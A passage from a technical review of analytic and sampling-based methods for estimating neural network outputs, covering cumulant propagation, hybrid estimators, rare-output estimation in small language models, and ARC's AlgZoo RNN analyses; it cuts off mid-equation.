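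On 20 networks, at the best strengths he tested, the learned correction reduced the squared error by 17 percent with 30,000 samples and 19 percent with 60,000. But five of the model's other inputs came from the same samples, so its predictions still followed some of their noise. The control accounted for 66.9 percent of the variance in the output's sampling noise before the correction and only 42.5 percent after it. In the contest, switching to the layer-22 control with its learned mean cut the error by 22.5 percent but improved the score by only 1.3 percent, because the analytic part required more compute.

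Replacing the propagation formulas entirely with a learned rule was much less successful. hyojun_kwon trained a rule that reduced the error of a single layer's step by 40 percent. But its final squared error was about 120 times that of the formulas when it was applied to all 32 layers in turn, because small consistent errors built up from layer to layer. Henry's layer-by-layer fitting avoids this problem.

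### Weighted blends

The simplest hybrid averages an analytic estimate and a sampled one. Let their mean squared errors be A and B, and suppose the errors are uncorrelated. With weight w on the analytic estimate, the blend has a mean squared error of

$$w^2A+(1-w)^2B.$$

The blend's error is smallest when the analytic estimate has weight w = B/(A + B), where A is the analytic estimate's error and B is the sampled estimate's. The blend's error is then AB/(A + B), which is less than either A or B. If B is three times A, the best weights are 0.75 for the analytic estimate and 0.25 for the sampled one, and the blend's error is 25 percent below A.

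Submission 328274, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), uses exactly these weights. It combines covariance propagation with 4,038 whitened antithetic samples on the Phase 2 networks. On 100 networks its squared error was 24.85 percent lower than that of covariance propagation alone.

The close match with 25 percent is partly a coincidence. The sampled estimate had 2.65 times the error of the analytic one, not three times, so uncorrelated errors would have given a reduction of 27.2 percent. The errors also had a small positive correlation of 0.038, which adds

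$$2\times0.75\times0.25\times0.038\times\sqrt{2.65}\approx0.023$$

to the blend's error as a fraction of A. This brings the reduction back to 24.8 percent. The best fixed weight was 0.734, and choosing the best weight for each network separately, which requires the true answers, would have improved the result by only another 1.7 percent.

The comparison with covariance propagation makes the blend's improvement look better than it is, because the blend used about four times as much compute (9.35 percent of the budget, against 2.35 percent). The comparison is still fair under the contest's scoring, since both are below the 10 percent threshold. If all the blend's compute had gone into whitened samples, we estimate that the error would have been about 2.6 times as large. But 504aldo's third-order cumulant propagation has a score about 56 times better than the blend's.

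In practice nobody knows A, so the weights have to come from test networks or from the estimates themselves. hyojun_kwon subtracts the estimated sampling variance from the average squared difference between the two estimates, and treats the remainder as the analytic estimate's squared bias. As the number of samples grows, B shrinks but A does not, so the analytic estimate should get less weight. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that when the contestant trim_qewas refitted a blend for 64 times the compute, the best analytic weight was zero.

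### Skipping neurons

Analysis can also reduce the computation each sample needs. An estimator can skip computing the activation of a neuron that is almost always off. If a neuron is almost always on, ReLU(z) = z for nearly every input, so the neuron is approximately linear and its mean output is close to the mean of z. Team SOX used a rough Gaussian calculation to classify neurons, treating those with α below −3 as off and those with α above 3 as on, then checked the borderline cases with a small sample. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the team reached a squared error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ and a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷.

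In radiant-allomancer's data, 57 percent of neurons had an α above 3 or below −3. At α = −3, a Gaussian pre-activation is positive 0.13 percent of the time, so setting the neuron's mean to zero causes an error of only about 0.0004 standard deviations. Neurons with a high α are always on, which makes their outputs easy to calculate, but their means are not easy to estimate accurately. Team SOX found that these neurons account for 74 percent of the squared error in the last layer, because they pass on all the sampling noise from earlier layers.

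Neurons that rarely turn on can still affect the output when they do, so skipping too many of them increases the error. The contestant ely2sh ran 1,024 test inputs and removed neurons that turned on fewer times than a threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 to 8 hardly changed the error, but at 16 the error doubled, and at 64 it was more than 50 times as large.

### Understanding or better sampling?

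ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour methods that improve understanding of the estimation problem over those that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants. By ARC's definition, none of the hybrids above is mechanistic, because their answers depend on the sampled inputs being representative. Submission 317660, for example, measures a neuron's skewness without explaining where it comes from. The submission's learned coefficients describe typical errors on random networks, and nothing suggests that they would work on other kinds of network.

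A control variate reduces error only if the analytic calculation predicts something about the network. hyojun_kwon presents the middle-layer control as a sampling method based on a structural insight, which is still of interest under the guidelines, and estimates that moving the analytic mean at layer 12 a fifth of the way to the true mean would be enough to beat the best existing control. The direction of the remaining error also matters. One learned method reduced the error in the layer's mean by 23 percent but increased the part that affects the output by 11 percent.

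The two views are compatible if we judge the analytic part by how much it improves the same sampler. By that measure, the analysis in Team Puffi's control reduces the squared error by 17.6 percent. The input points, which are chosen without looking at the weights, give a larger improvement over independent sampling.

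## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Low probability estimation means estimating the probability of an event that is too rare for sampling to find. The output is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, as with the Alignment Research Center's catastrophe detector. The comparisons so far concern outputs that vary moderately from one input to the next.

As with random 3-SAT, always guessing zero can be more accurate than sampling when the event is rare. For an event of probability p, guessing zero has a squared error of p², while sampling with N inputs has an expected squared error of about p/N, which is larger whenever p is below 1/N. At p = 1/(100N), sampling's root mean squared error is about ten times that of guessing zero. A useful method therefore has to be more accurate than both.

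### A threshold at the end of a random network

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events by changing the last activation function of their random ReLU networks so that each neuron in the last hidden layer output 1 if its pre-activation exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers.

The probability of exceeding a given threshold varies widely between neurons because their means differ. In a wide network, the pre-activation of a fourth-layer neuron has a standard deviation of about 0.9 over inputs, and the means have a standard deviation of about 1.1 across neurons. By the Gaussian formula, a neuron with mean 0 exceeds the threshold with probability 4 × 10⁻⁴, and one with mean −1.1 does so with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶. Wu and colleagues sorted the probabilities into seven ranges, each spanning a factor of ten, and used 205 random seeds in total.

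The experiment compared the factorized algorithm at K = 3 with sampling given a similar number of FLOPs, enough for N = 5,695 inputs, so 1/N is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent, while the formula above gives about 1,000 percent for sampling. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all the baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/N, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸. For even rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

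The table lists the methods from best to worst for probabilities below 1/N.

| Method | Source of mean and variance | Source of third cumulant |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulant propagation | Weights | Weights |
| Sampling with cumulant extrapolation | Samples | Samples |
| Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation | Samples | Ignored |
| Always zero | None | None |
| Plain sampling | None, counts events directly | None |

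Gaussian extrapolation measures the mean and variance of each pre-activation and calculates how often a Gaussian with those values would exceed 3. It performed about the same when cumulant propagation supplied the mean and variance, so most of its error comes from ignoring the higher cumulants. Cumulant extrapolation also measures the third cumulant and uses the propagation formula only for the final threshold. Since it did worse than full propagation, calculating the cumulants from the weights seems more accurate than measuring them. The comparison is imperfect because propagation with K = 3 also tracks a one-number summary of the fourth-order cumulants.

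The single-neuron formula of cumulant propagation explains why the third cumulant matters so much here. Let t be the distance from a neuron's mean to the threshold, in standard deviations, and let s be the skewness. Then

$$\Pr[Z>3]\approx 1-\Phi(t)+\frac{s}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,p(t),$$

where Φ and p are the distribution function and density of a standard Gaussian. A skewness of 0.05 raises the probability by 22 percent at t = 3, 53 percent at t = 4 and 104 percent at t = 5. With a skewness of −0.05, the estimate at t = 5 would be slightly negative, so the third-order formula eventually breaks down far enough into the tail.

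Measuring the skewness accurately takes many samples. For a nearly Gaussian variable, the standard error of the measured skewness is about √(6/N), or 0.03 with 5,695 samples. At probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, this noise alone would cause a relative error of roughly 50 percent, more than the total error of cumulant propagation.

### Importance sampling in language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an earlier paper from the Alignment Research Center, studied rare outputs of trained transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. (Gabriel Wu also wrote the thesis on deduction-projection estimators.) A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of text, and gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. At temperature zero, it outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how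 often the model outputs a chosen target token when its input is random.

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, gives examples of the eight input distributions. One consists of random hexadecimal characters, another of random English words, and a third of tokens from Python code ending in a colon. In a fourth, random capital letters and punctuation follow the phrase "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". In all eight, the token at each position is independent of the others.

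For each distribution, Wu and Hilton chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimators could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) forward passes. With that many samples, even a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear only 0.66 times on average.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If P(x) is the original probability of input x and Q(x) the new one, each sample that triggers the event counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. For example, suppose the event requires a particular token in each of three positions, and each has probability 1/100, so the event has probability 10⁻⁶. If we raise each token's probability to 1/2, the event occurs in one sample out of eight, and each occurrence counts as (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. The average is still 10⁻⁶, but a relative error of 10 percent now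 takes about 700 samples instead of 100 million.

Wu and Hilton had to find a suitable Q automatically. Their Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent and changes the probability of token x at position i to

$$Q_i(x)\propto P_i(x)\,e^{s_i(x)/T}.$$

The score sᵢ(x) uses gradients to estimate how much token x at position i would raise the target's logit, averaged over inputs drawn from Q. The constant T controls how much Q differs from P.

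ITGIS cannot represent interactions between tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, for example, changing the probabilities separately at each position may not help much. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead scores the whole input by the target's logit, M_t(x):

$$Q(x)\propto P(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

This distribution does not factor into independent distributions for each token position, so MHIS samples from it with a random walk. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their probability under Q. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

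### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling needs to find at least one input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton's other two methods avoid this by fitting a distribution to activations or logits from ordinary samples and calculating the event's probability under that distribution. They call this activation extrapolation. Gabriel Wu presents the methods in his thesis as simplified deduction-projection estimators.

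Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit, fits a Gaussian to this difference, and estimates the probability that it reaches zero. GLD closely resembles Gaussian extrapolation in the random-network experiment.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each vector of final-layer activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. Part a lies along one direction, chosen separately for each target token, and b is the remainder. QLD then treats the parts as independent, so it can combine a from one sample with b from any other. With 65,536 samples this gives 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the fraction of them that produce the target. QLD uses a sorting method to count these without checking each combination.

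Hilton says the idea for QLD came from trying to model the logits as Gaussian, which did not capture the tails of their distribution well. QLD needs no Gaussian assumption, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If they do, combinations of these parts may be more or less likely to produce the target than real activations are.

### The ranking and its dependence on the score

Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

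$$r-\ln r-1.$$

A tenfold underestimate scores 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4, where lower is better. (The Alignment Research Center's summary prints the ratio upside down, which would penalize overestimates more.)

An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first transformed each estimate x into axᶜ + b, fitting a, b and c for each method to the true probabilities of other target tokens. A method that always returns zero then becomes a constant guess, whose loss serves as the score for plain sampling.

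Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than GLD, which barely improved on the constant. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because linear approximations are less accurate for larger models, where interactions between tokens matter more. Importance sampling could have a larger lead with more advanced samplers, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, which the Alignment Research Center did not try.

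Parulekar and Liu (2026) reuse the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They object that the transformation requires true probabilities, which would not be available in practice. Without it, ITGIS and MHIS often return exactly zero for the rarest targets, because they find no input that produces those targets. They introduce a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates.

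They also propose a new method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method

1. fits a distribution to the model's final-layer activations and draws a population of points from it,
2. scores each point by the target's logit minus the highest other logit,
3. discards the points with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of the rest,
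4. moves the points by a random walk that never drops below the current score threshold, and
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 with higher thresholds until the target's logit is the highest.

The estimate is the product of the fractions of points that survive each round. If a tenth survive each round, nine rounds are enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹.

Under a loss that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat all three older methods tested (ITGIS, MHIS and QLD) on the 1- and 4-layer models and tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. Under a loss that penalizes underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate. Importance sampling's lead in the original experiment therefore depends partly on how one treats estimates of zero.

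The probabilities used as ground truth are also uncertain because they are estimated from 2³² samples. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times, which gives a relative standard error of 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu find that this noise is small compared with the differences in error between tokens, but it affects comparisons for the rarest targets.

Other recent work defines the event differently. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt and estimate how often random sampling of the model's output produces a harmful completion. They sample from a version of the model altered to make harm more common, then reweight the results as in importance sampling. Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme-value statistics to forecast how risks grow from a small evaluation to large-scale deployment. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts*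 measures failure rates in interpolated models, where failures are common, and extrapolates to cases where they are rare. This relies on an observed log-linear relation that may not hold in other settings.

### Why the rankings differ

An analytic method performed best on random networks, but on trained transformers the best method under Wu and Hilton's scoring was importance sampling. Both experiments tested only two of the same methods, plain sampling and a form of Gaussian extrapolation, and Gaussian extrapolation did better each time.

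Wu and colleagues did not include importance sampling among their baselines, and it might have performed best there too. In the simplest case, where a pre-activation is a linear function of Gaussian inputs, importance sampling can shift the inputs so that the neuron exceeds the threshold half the time. We estimate that 5,695 samples would then give an error of about 3 percent at a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is a tenth of the limit reported for cumulant propagation. A network with 4 hidden layers is far from linear, so the real error would be larger, but the published experiment doesn't show by how much.

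The activations also have different distributions. The pre-activations of wide random networks are nearly Gaussian, with small deviations that cumulant propagation can calculate. Parulekar and Liu found that a few dimensions of the transformers' final-layer activations have far larger values than the rest. In their tuning of GA-AMLS, replacing its heavy-tailed distribution with a Gaussian made the median loss about five times as large. These transformers have width 512, twice that of the random networks, so narrow layers do not explain the difference. Training is a plausible cause, but the architecture and the token inputs also differ, and neither experiment tested the same transformers with random weights.

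QLD and GLD also use much less information than cumulant propagation, which uses the weights of every layer. Hilton acknowledges that they start from sampled activations and analyse only the final layer. In the random-network experiment, replacing calculated cumulants with sampled ones made the estimates worse. A method that models a transformer layer by layer might therefore do better than QLD, but Wu and Hilton leave this for future work.

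Wu and Hilton's task may have been unusually easy for importance sampling, because gradients often led to inputs that produced the target token. The Alignment Research Center gives a harder example, in which a model hashes its input with SHA-256 to produce a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that hash.

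## Small trained networks

Training adjusts weights jointly, which breaks the independence that cumulant propagation relies on. Attempts to estimate a trained network's average output from all its weights have so far focused on very small networks and on wide networks with only one trained layer.

### The AlgZoo models

ARC's AlgZoo collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on one of four kinds of simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on the networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 0.2, 1.5, −0.5, 0.8, the right answer is the fourth position.

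The models for this task are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read their input one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. The model M_{d,n} reads n numbers x₀, …, x_{n−1} and has d hidden neurons, which start at zero:

$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\big),\qquad \text{logits}=W^{oh}h_n.$$

Its answer is the position with the highest logit. The three matrices have d², d and nd entries, so M₂,₂ has 10 parameters, M₄,₃ has 32 and M₁₆,₁₀ has 432.

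The quantity to estimate is the model's accuracy, the probability that it answers correctly when the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers. If the accuracy is p, estimating it by sampling N inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N.

### The 10-parameter model

M₂,₂'s task is just to identify the smaller of two numbers. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. In this version, the two hidden neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀) after the first step, and ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁) after the second. The logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the first is higher exactly when x₀ is the smaller number.

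The trained model is slightly imperfect. The difference between its logits is linear on each of six wedges of the plane, where it has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ with positive coefficients. In four of the wedges, checking which coefficient is larger proves that the model always answers correctly. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. The model would always be correct in these two only if the coefficients were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

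This tilts the model's decision boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of these two wedges. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction, so the error rate is the total angle of the two slivers divided by 2π:

$$\frac{2/4096}{2\pi}\approx\frac1{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need about 1.3 million inputs to estimate the error rate to within 10 percent.

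ARC also judges explanations by surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts used in the explanation are and how surprising the accuracy still is once we know them. A fact with a one-in-two chance of being true counts as one bit. For M₂,₂, checking the signs and sizes of weights adds 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four wedges adds 4, and finding two pairs of coefficients equal to within one part in 2¹¹ adds 22. Almost no surprise remains after the calculation, so the total is about 40 bits.

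ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. ARC thinks a match at 40 bits is plausible, but nobody has measured how much selection took place.

### Why larger models are harder

Checking every linear region soon becomes impossible as these networks grow. In his thesis on deduction-projection estimators, Gabriel Wu shows that an RNN of this kind with d neurons and n steps has at most 2^(nd) regions, because each neuron can be on or off at each step. This upper bound is 16 for M₂,₂, 4,096 for M₄,₃ and about 10⁴⁸ for M₁₆,₁₀.

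For M₄,₃, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries of the weights. It produced two estimates that use different amounts of compute, and reports that they roughly match sampling when averaged over noisy copies of the model. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this model, though it is less sure of this than it is for M₂,₂.

M₁₆,₁₀ has too many regions even for this approach, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognizable function. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest input so far. Suppose their sum is m, the maximum of zero and all earlier inputs, and the next input is x. The weights then give approximately

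$$h_2\leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(m)=m,\qquad h_4\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(x-m)=\max(x,m)-m,$$

so the new sum is the new maximum. Neuron 2 on its own holds the maximum without the latest input. Neuron 6 uses this value one step later to compute the maximum of all inputs except the next-to-last, minus the last input. Neuron 1 does the same but leaves out the input before that.

These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out an input changes the maximum only if that input is the largest, which lowers it to the second-largest value. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all 10 leave-one-out maxima. It has 22 hidden neurons, six more than the trained model.

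| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | Analytic estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₂,₂ | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient |
| M₄,₃ | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | About equal |
| M₁₆,₁₀ | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No competitive estimate |

The analysis of M₁₆,₁₀ explains the weights of only 5 of its 16 hidden neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and ARC has not calculated how their errors affect the accuracy.

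M₁₆,₁₀ takes about 5,800 FLOPs per input, so with 58 million FLOPs, sampling can use 10,000 inputs and has a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. To compete with sampling, an estimator with the same budget would need to match that error on average over many similar models. Guessing that the model is always right gives an error of 4.7 points, which sampling matches with about 20 inputs.

ARC says that matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models, including M₁₆,₁₀, would be "a major research breakthrough". It has made M₁₆,₁₀ an open challenge. It expects a solution to combine features like the leave-one-out maxima with the region-by-region analysis used for the smaller models, and to do this mostly by algorithm instead of by hand.

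### An algorithm for estimating accuracy

Gabriel Wu had already written an algorithm in 2025 that estimates the accuracy of RNNs on this task without human analysis of each model. Like covariance propagation, it is a deduction-projection estimator, so its design depends on a family of distributions and a measure of how close two distributions are. Covariance propagation uses Gaussians and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under this divergence, the closest Gaussian to a distribution is the one with the same mean and covariance.

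Trained networks may need a richer family of distributions to describe their activations. In *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson describe activations as a weighted sum of independent random features plus Gaussian noise. A variational auto-encoder learns such a description by gradient descent, normally from sampled activations. They prove that, under their assumptions, its loss can be calculated without samples. The calculation needs the distribution of activations along only a few directions at a time, which can be found by adding the independent features one by one. But the method allows only one nonlinear direction per layer, so each layer of an ordinary MLP has to be converted into many layers.

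Gabriel Wu's estimator for RNNs, called Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP), uses a mixture of Gaussians. It

1. starts with one Gaussian for each choice of largest and second-largest input, adjusted to fit that ordering,
2. splits every Gaussian in two at each ReLU, one for inputs that turn the neuron on and one for inputs that leave it off, and fits a new Gaussian to each part,
3. keeps only the 10,000 most probable Gaussians after each split, and
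4. calculates how probable it is that the correct logit is highest within each remaining Gaussian, and averages the results.

Each Gaussian is labeled with which neurons are on, so the network is linear within it. The errors come from approximating a Gaussian cut by a plane as another Gaussian, and from discarding the less probable Gaussians. An RNN with 8 inputs and 6 hidden neurons has up to 1.6 × 10¹⁶ combinations of ordering and on/off pattern, so the algorithm may discard almost all of them.

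The thesis describes how accurate GMHP's estimates are for only one model, which has 4 inputs and 3 hidden neurons. Those estimates were consistently many percentage points too low. Sampling easily avoids errors this large. For example, if a model is right 85 percent of the time, an estimate from 50 random inputs is typically off by 5 percentage points. Gabriel Wu leaves a comparison of GMHP with sampling at equal compute to future work.

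### Training for accuracy

Gabriel Wu wanted to use GMHP mainly for training. A classifier is either right or wrong on each input, and a tiny change in its weights almost never changes the result. The gradient of sampled accuracy is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't improve it. People usually train classifiers on cross-entropy loss instead, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. But the weights with the lowest cross-entropy are not always the most accurate ones. An analytic estimate of accuracy varies smoothly with the weights, so we can train on it directly.

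With only three inputs, an exact calculation is possible. Each linear region corresponds to a polygon on a sphere, and Girard's formula gives the area of an N-sided polygon on a unit sphere as the sum of its angles minus (N − 2)π. With three hidden neurons, there are at most 3,072 polygons to add up.

For each size of network, Gabriel Wu trained five models on cross-entropy, kept the most accurate one, and continued training it on other objectives. For the model with three inputs and three hidden neurons, training on exact accuracy raised the accuracy from 83.8 to 85.4 percent, a gain of 1.58 percentage points. The largest gain from a sampled loss was 0.93 points. But training on exact accuracy was unstable, and as it continued, the accuracy fell for a while to 83.1 percent.

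He then compared GMHP with sampled losses on 16 larger models, all with fewer than 100 parameters. GMHP usually improved on the cross-entropy model, even though its estimates can be far off. A gradient can still point in a useful direction if the estimate is too low by a similar amount for all nearby weights.

The thesis calls this the first compelling example of deductive estimators beating traditional machine learning. But the most accurate models usually came from a sampled loss that Gabriel Wu designed for the comparison. It takes the margin m by which the correct logit exceeds the highest other logit, and applies a steep but smooth step:

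$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,m/0.01}}.$$

This is close to 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is a smoothed error rate. Since this sampled loss usually did better than GMHP, much of GMHP's advantage over cross-entropy probably comes from optimizing for accuracy, and little of it from avoiding samples. But the exact calculation beat the smoothed loss on the three-input model above, which suggests that a more accurate analytic estimate could help more.

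GMHP also depends on the task, because it uses the fact that simple linear inequalities determine the right answer. Gabriel Wu does not know how to extend it to tasks where the correct answers have more complicated boundaries.

### Distillation without samples

Cumulant propagation can also supply a loss for training, since its estimates are differentiable. Wu and colleagues tested this in 2026 with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a random ReLU network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers and 16 inputs and outputs. If A and B are the same output of the teacher and the student, the loss is the average over outputs of

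$$\mathbb E[(A-B)^2]=(\mathbb E[A]-\mathbb E[B])^2+\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The covariance between teacher and student was estimated by treating the two as one network with 24 neurons in each hidden layer and no connections between the halves. Both halves receive the same Gaussian input. Covariance propagation (K = 2) then gives every term in the formula. Gradient descent changes only the student's weights.

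The baseline for training on the analytic estimate was ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 36 random inputs per step, which takes a similar number of FLOPs. Both methods ran for 256 steps with separately tuned learning rates. Learning only the teacher's mean outputs would give a loss of about 0.23. Both students learned more than that, but training on the analytic estimate was slightly less efficient than training on random inputs.

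Wu and colleagues suggest that the method may lose accuracy as training moves the student away from random weights. They also point out that sampled losses are noisy but unbiased, and much of the noise cancels over the 256 steps because each step uses new inputs. The analytic loss has no noise, but its bias changes little from one step to the next. If the estimated loss is lowest at slightly wrong weights, more training only brings the student closer to those weights.

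This bias may arise partly because covariance propagation keeps only the first term of the series for the covariance of two different neurons. Suppose a student neuron copies a teacher neuron perfectly, and their shared pre-activation is a standard Gaussian. Each activation has a variance of 0.341, and their true covariance is also 0.341, but the estimated covariance is 0.25. The estimated mean squared difference between the two neurons is then 2 × (0.341 − 0.25), or about 0.18, when the true value is zero. The estimate is therefore least accurate for the close matches that distillation is meant to produce. Exact covariance formulas such as those of Kuang and Lin would remove this error from the first hidden layer.

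The student is also only twice as wide as it is deep, which makes this a hard test for cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues chose small networks because the learning problem can be difficult with much wider teachers.

Training on propagated statistics predates this experiment and has worked with real data. Wu and colleagues describe how Fischer and colleagues (2022) used it to train small models on problems including MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The calculation starts from the cumulants of the images in each class, such as the mean and covariance of all images of a 3, instead of from a standard Gaussian. Training therefore uses no other information from the images.

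### A trained second layer

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center also began work on a wide network in which only the second layer is trained. The first layer has random weights and feeds n₁ hidden neurons, where n₁ is very large compared with the number of inputs n₀. The second layer combines them into a single number,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}v_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

and a final nonlinear function turns f(x) into the output. The weights vᵢ are the trained ones. The goal is an estimator that matches sampling for every possible choice of v, on average over the random first layer.

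If we knew all the cumulants of f(x), we could calculate the mean output. Cumulant propagation keeps only the low-order cumulants, but the higher-order ones may be large when training can set v freely.

A quadratic function shows how this happens. Suppose that

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\lambda_j\,(x_j^2-1),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \kappa_r=\frac{(r-1)!}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\lambda_j^{\,r}$$

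for the cumulant κ_r of every order r from 2 up. The table compares a function that depends equally on 100 inputs with one that depends on a single input. It divides each cumulant by the matching power of the standard deviation so that the scale of f does not matter.

| Order of cumulant | 100 equal λs | One nonzero λ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 480 |

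In the first case f is nearly Gaussian, and a few cumulants describe it well. In the second the cumulants grow with their order, so there is no good order at which to truncate them. Training can produce something like the second case by giving positive vᵢ to neurons with a large weight on one input and negative vᵢ to the rest. The neurons' contributions then add up along that input and largely cancel along the others.

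The Alignment Research Center's alternative is to describe the function f itself. It approximates f by a polynomial in the inputs and collects the Hermite coefficients of each degree d in a tensor with d indices, each running from 1 to n₀. For the quadratic function above, the only nonzero tensor is a matrix A with the λs on its diagonal. The third cumulant is

$$\kappa_3=\sum_{i,j,k}A_{ij}A_{jk}A_{ki},$$

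which joins three copies of A in a ring by summing over shared indices. In general, each cumulant of f is an infinite sum over the ways of joining copies of the coefficient tensors.

The estimator receives the tensors as advice. They fit in the advice as long as the number of samples to match, 1/ε², is smaller than the number of hidden neurons. For example, with 10 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, the degree-4 tensor has 10,000 entries, the same as the number of trained weights. The Alignment Research Center believes that a second algorithm could learn the tensors during training, as the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle requires.

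The unsolved step in 2025 was adding up the infinite sum fast enough. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. If it is large but not enormous, the estimator needs faster ways to evaluate each term and a way to recognize terms small enough to skip. The Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress on both, but had no complete solution. It also warned that the resulting algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity, though a method that matches sampling for the worst choice of v might do better on typical ones.

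Even a complete solution would not cover networks with more layers, trained first layers, or hidden layers about as wide as the input. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed learned MLPs as an open problem and thought that solving it would probably require access to the training process.

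## Whether the methods can extend to trained networks

Cumulant propagation can be run on a trained MLP, since the algorithm needs only the weights. But all the reasons to expect an accurate answer depend on random weights and Gaussian inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get accurate estimates for trained networks by using an explanation that grows as the network trains, but so far this is mostly a set of ideas.

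### The assumptions that training breaks

The error analysis by Wu and colleagues averages over independent weights, so most terms have random signs and cancel. Training gives weights related signs. Suppose training adds the same vector, of length 1, to the weight vectors of two first-layer neurons in a network of width 256. Before training, each weight vector has length about √2, and the neurons' pre-activations typically have a correlation of about ±0.06. Training raises their variances from about 2 to 3 and their covariance from about 0 to 1, so the correlation becomes about 1/3, even though each weight changes by only about 0.06, less than its typical size of 0.09. Covariance propagation then underestimates the covariance of the two activations by about 10 percent, and the error is the same in a wider network. If training also gives the next layer's weights matching signs, such errors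 add up instead of cancelling.

The theorems also bound only the average error over random weights, so the error can be very large for rare networks. Training searches through many networks and could find one of these. Sampling doesn't have this weakness, because its error formula holds for every fixed network.

Cumulant propagation starts from the exact cumulants of the input. Wu and colleagues name board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as cases where people can specify the inputs formally, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of requests people send to a chatbot.

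### A conjunction that low-order cumulants miss

A small constructed network shows how a learned feature can escape the algorithm completely. One of its hidden layers has four neurons, each of which outputs 1 (on) or 0 (off) with equal probability. The first three depend on the signs of three separate Gaussian inputs. Earlier layers turn the fourth on exactly when an odd number of the first three are on. (A ReLU network with biases and large weights can come very close to this.) The next layer has one neuron,

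$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4-3),$$

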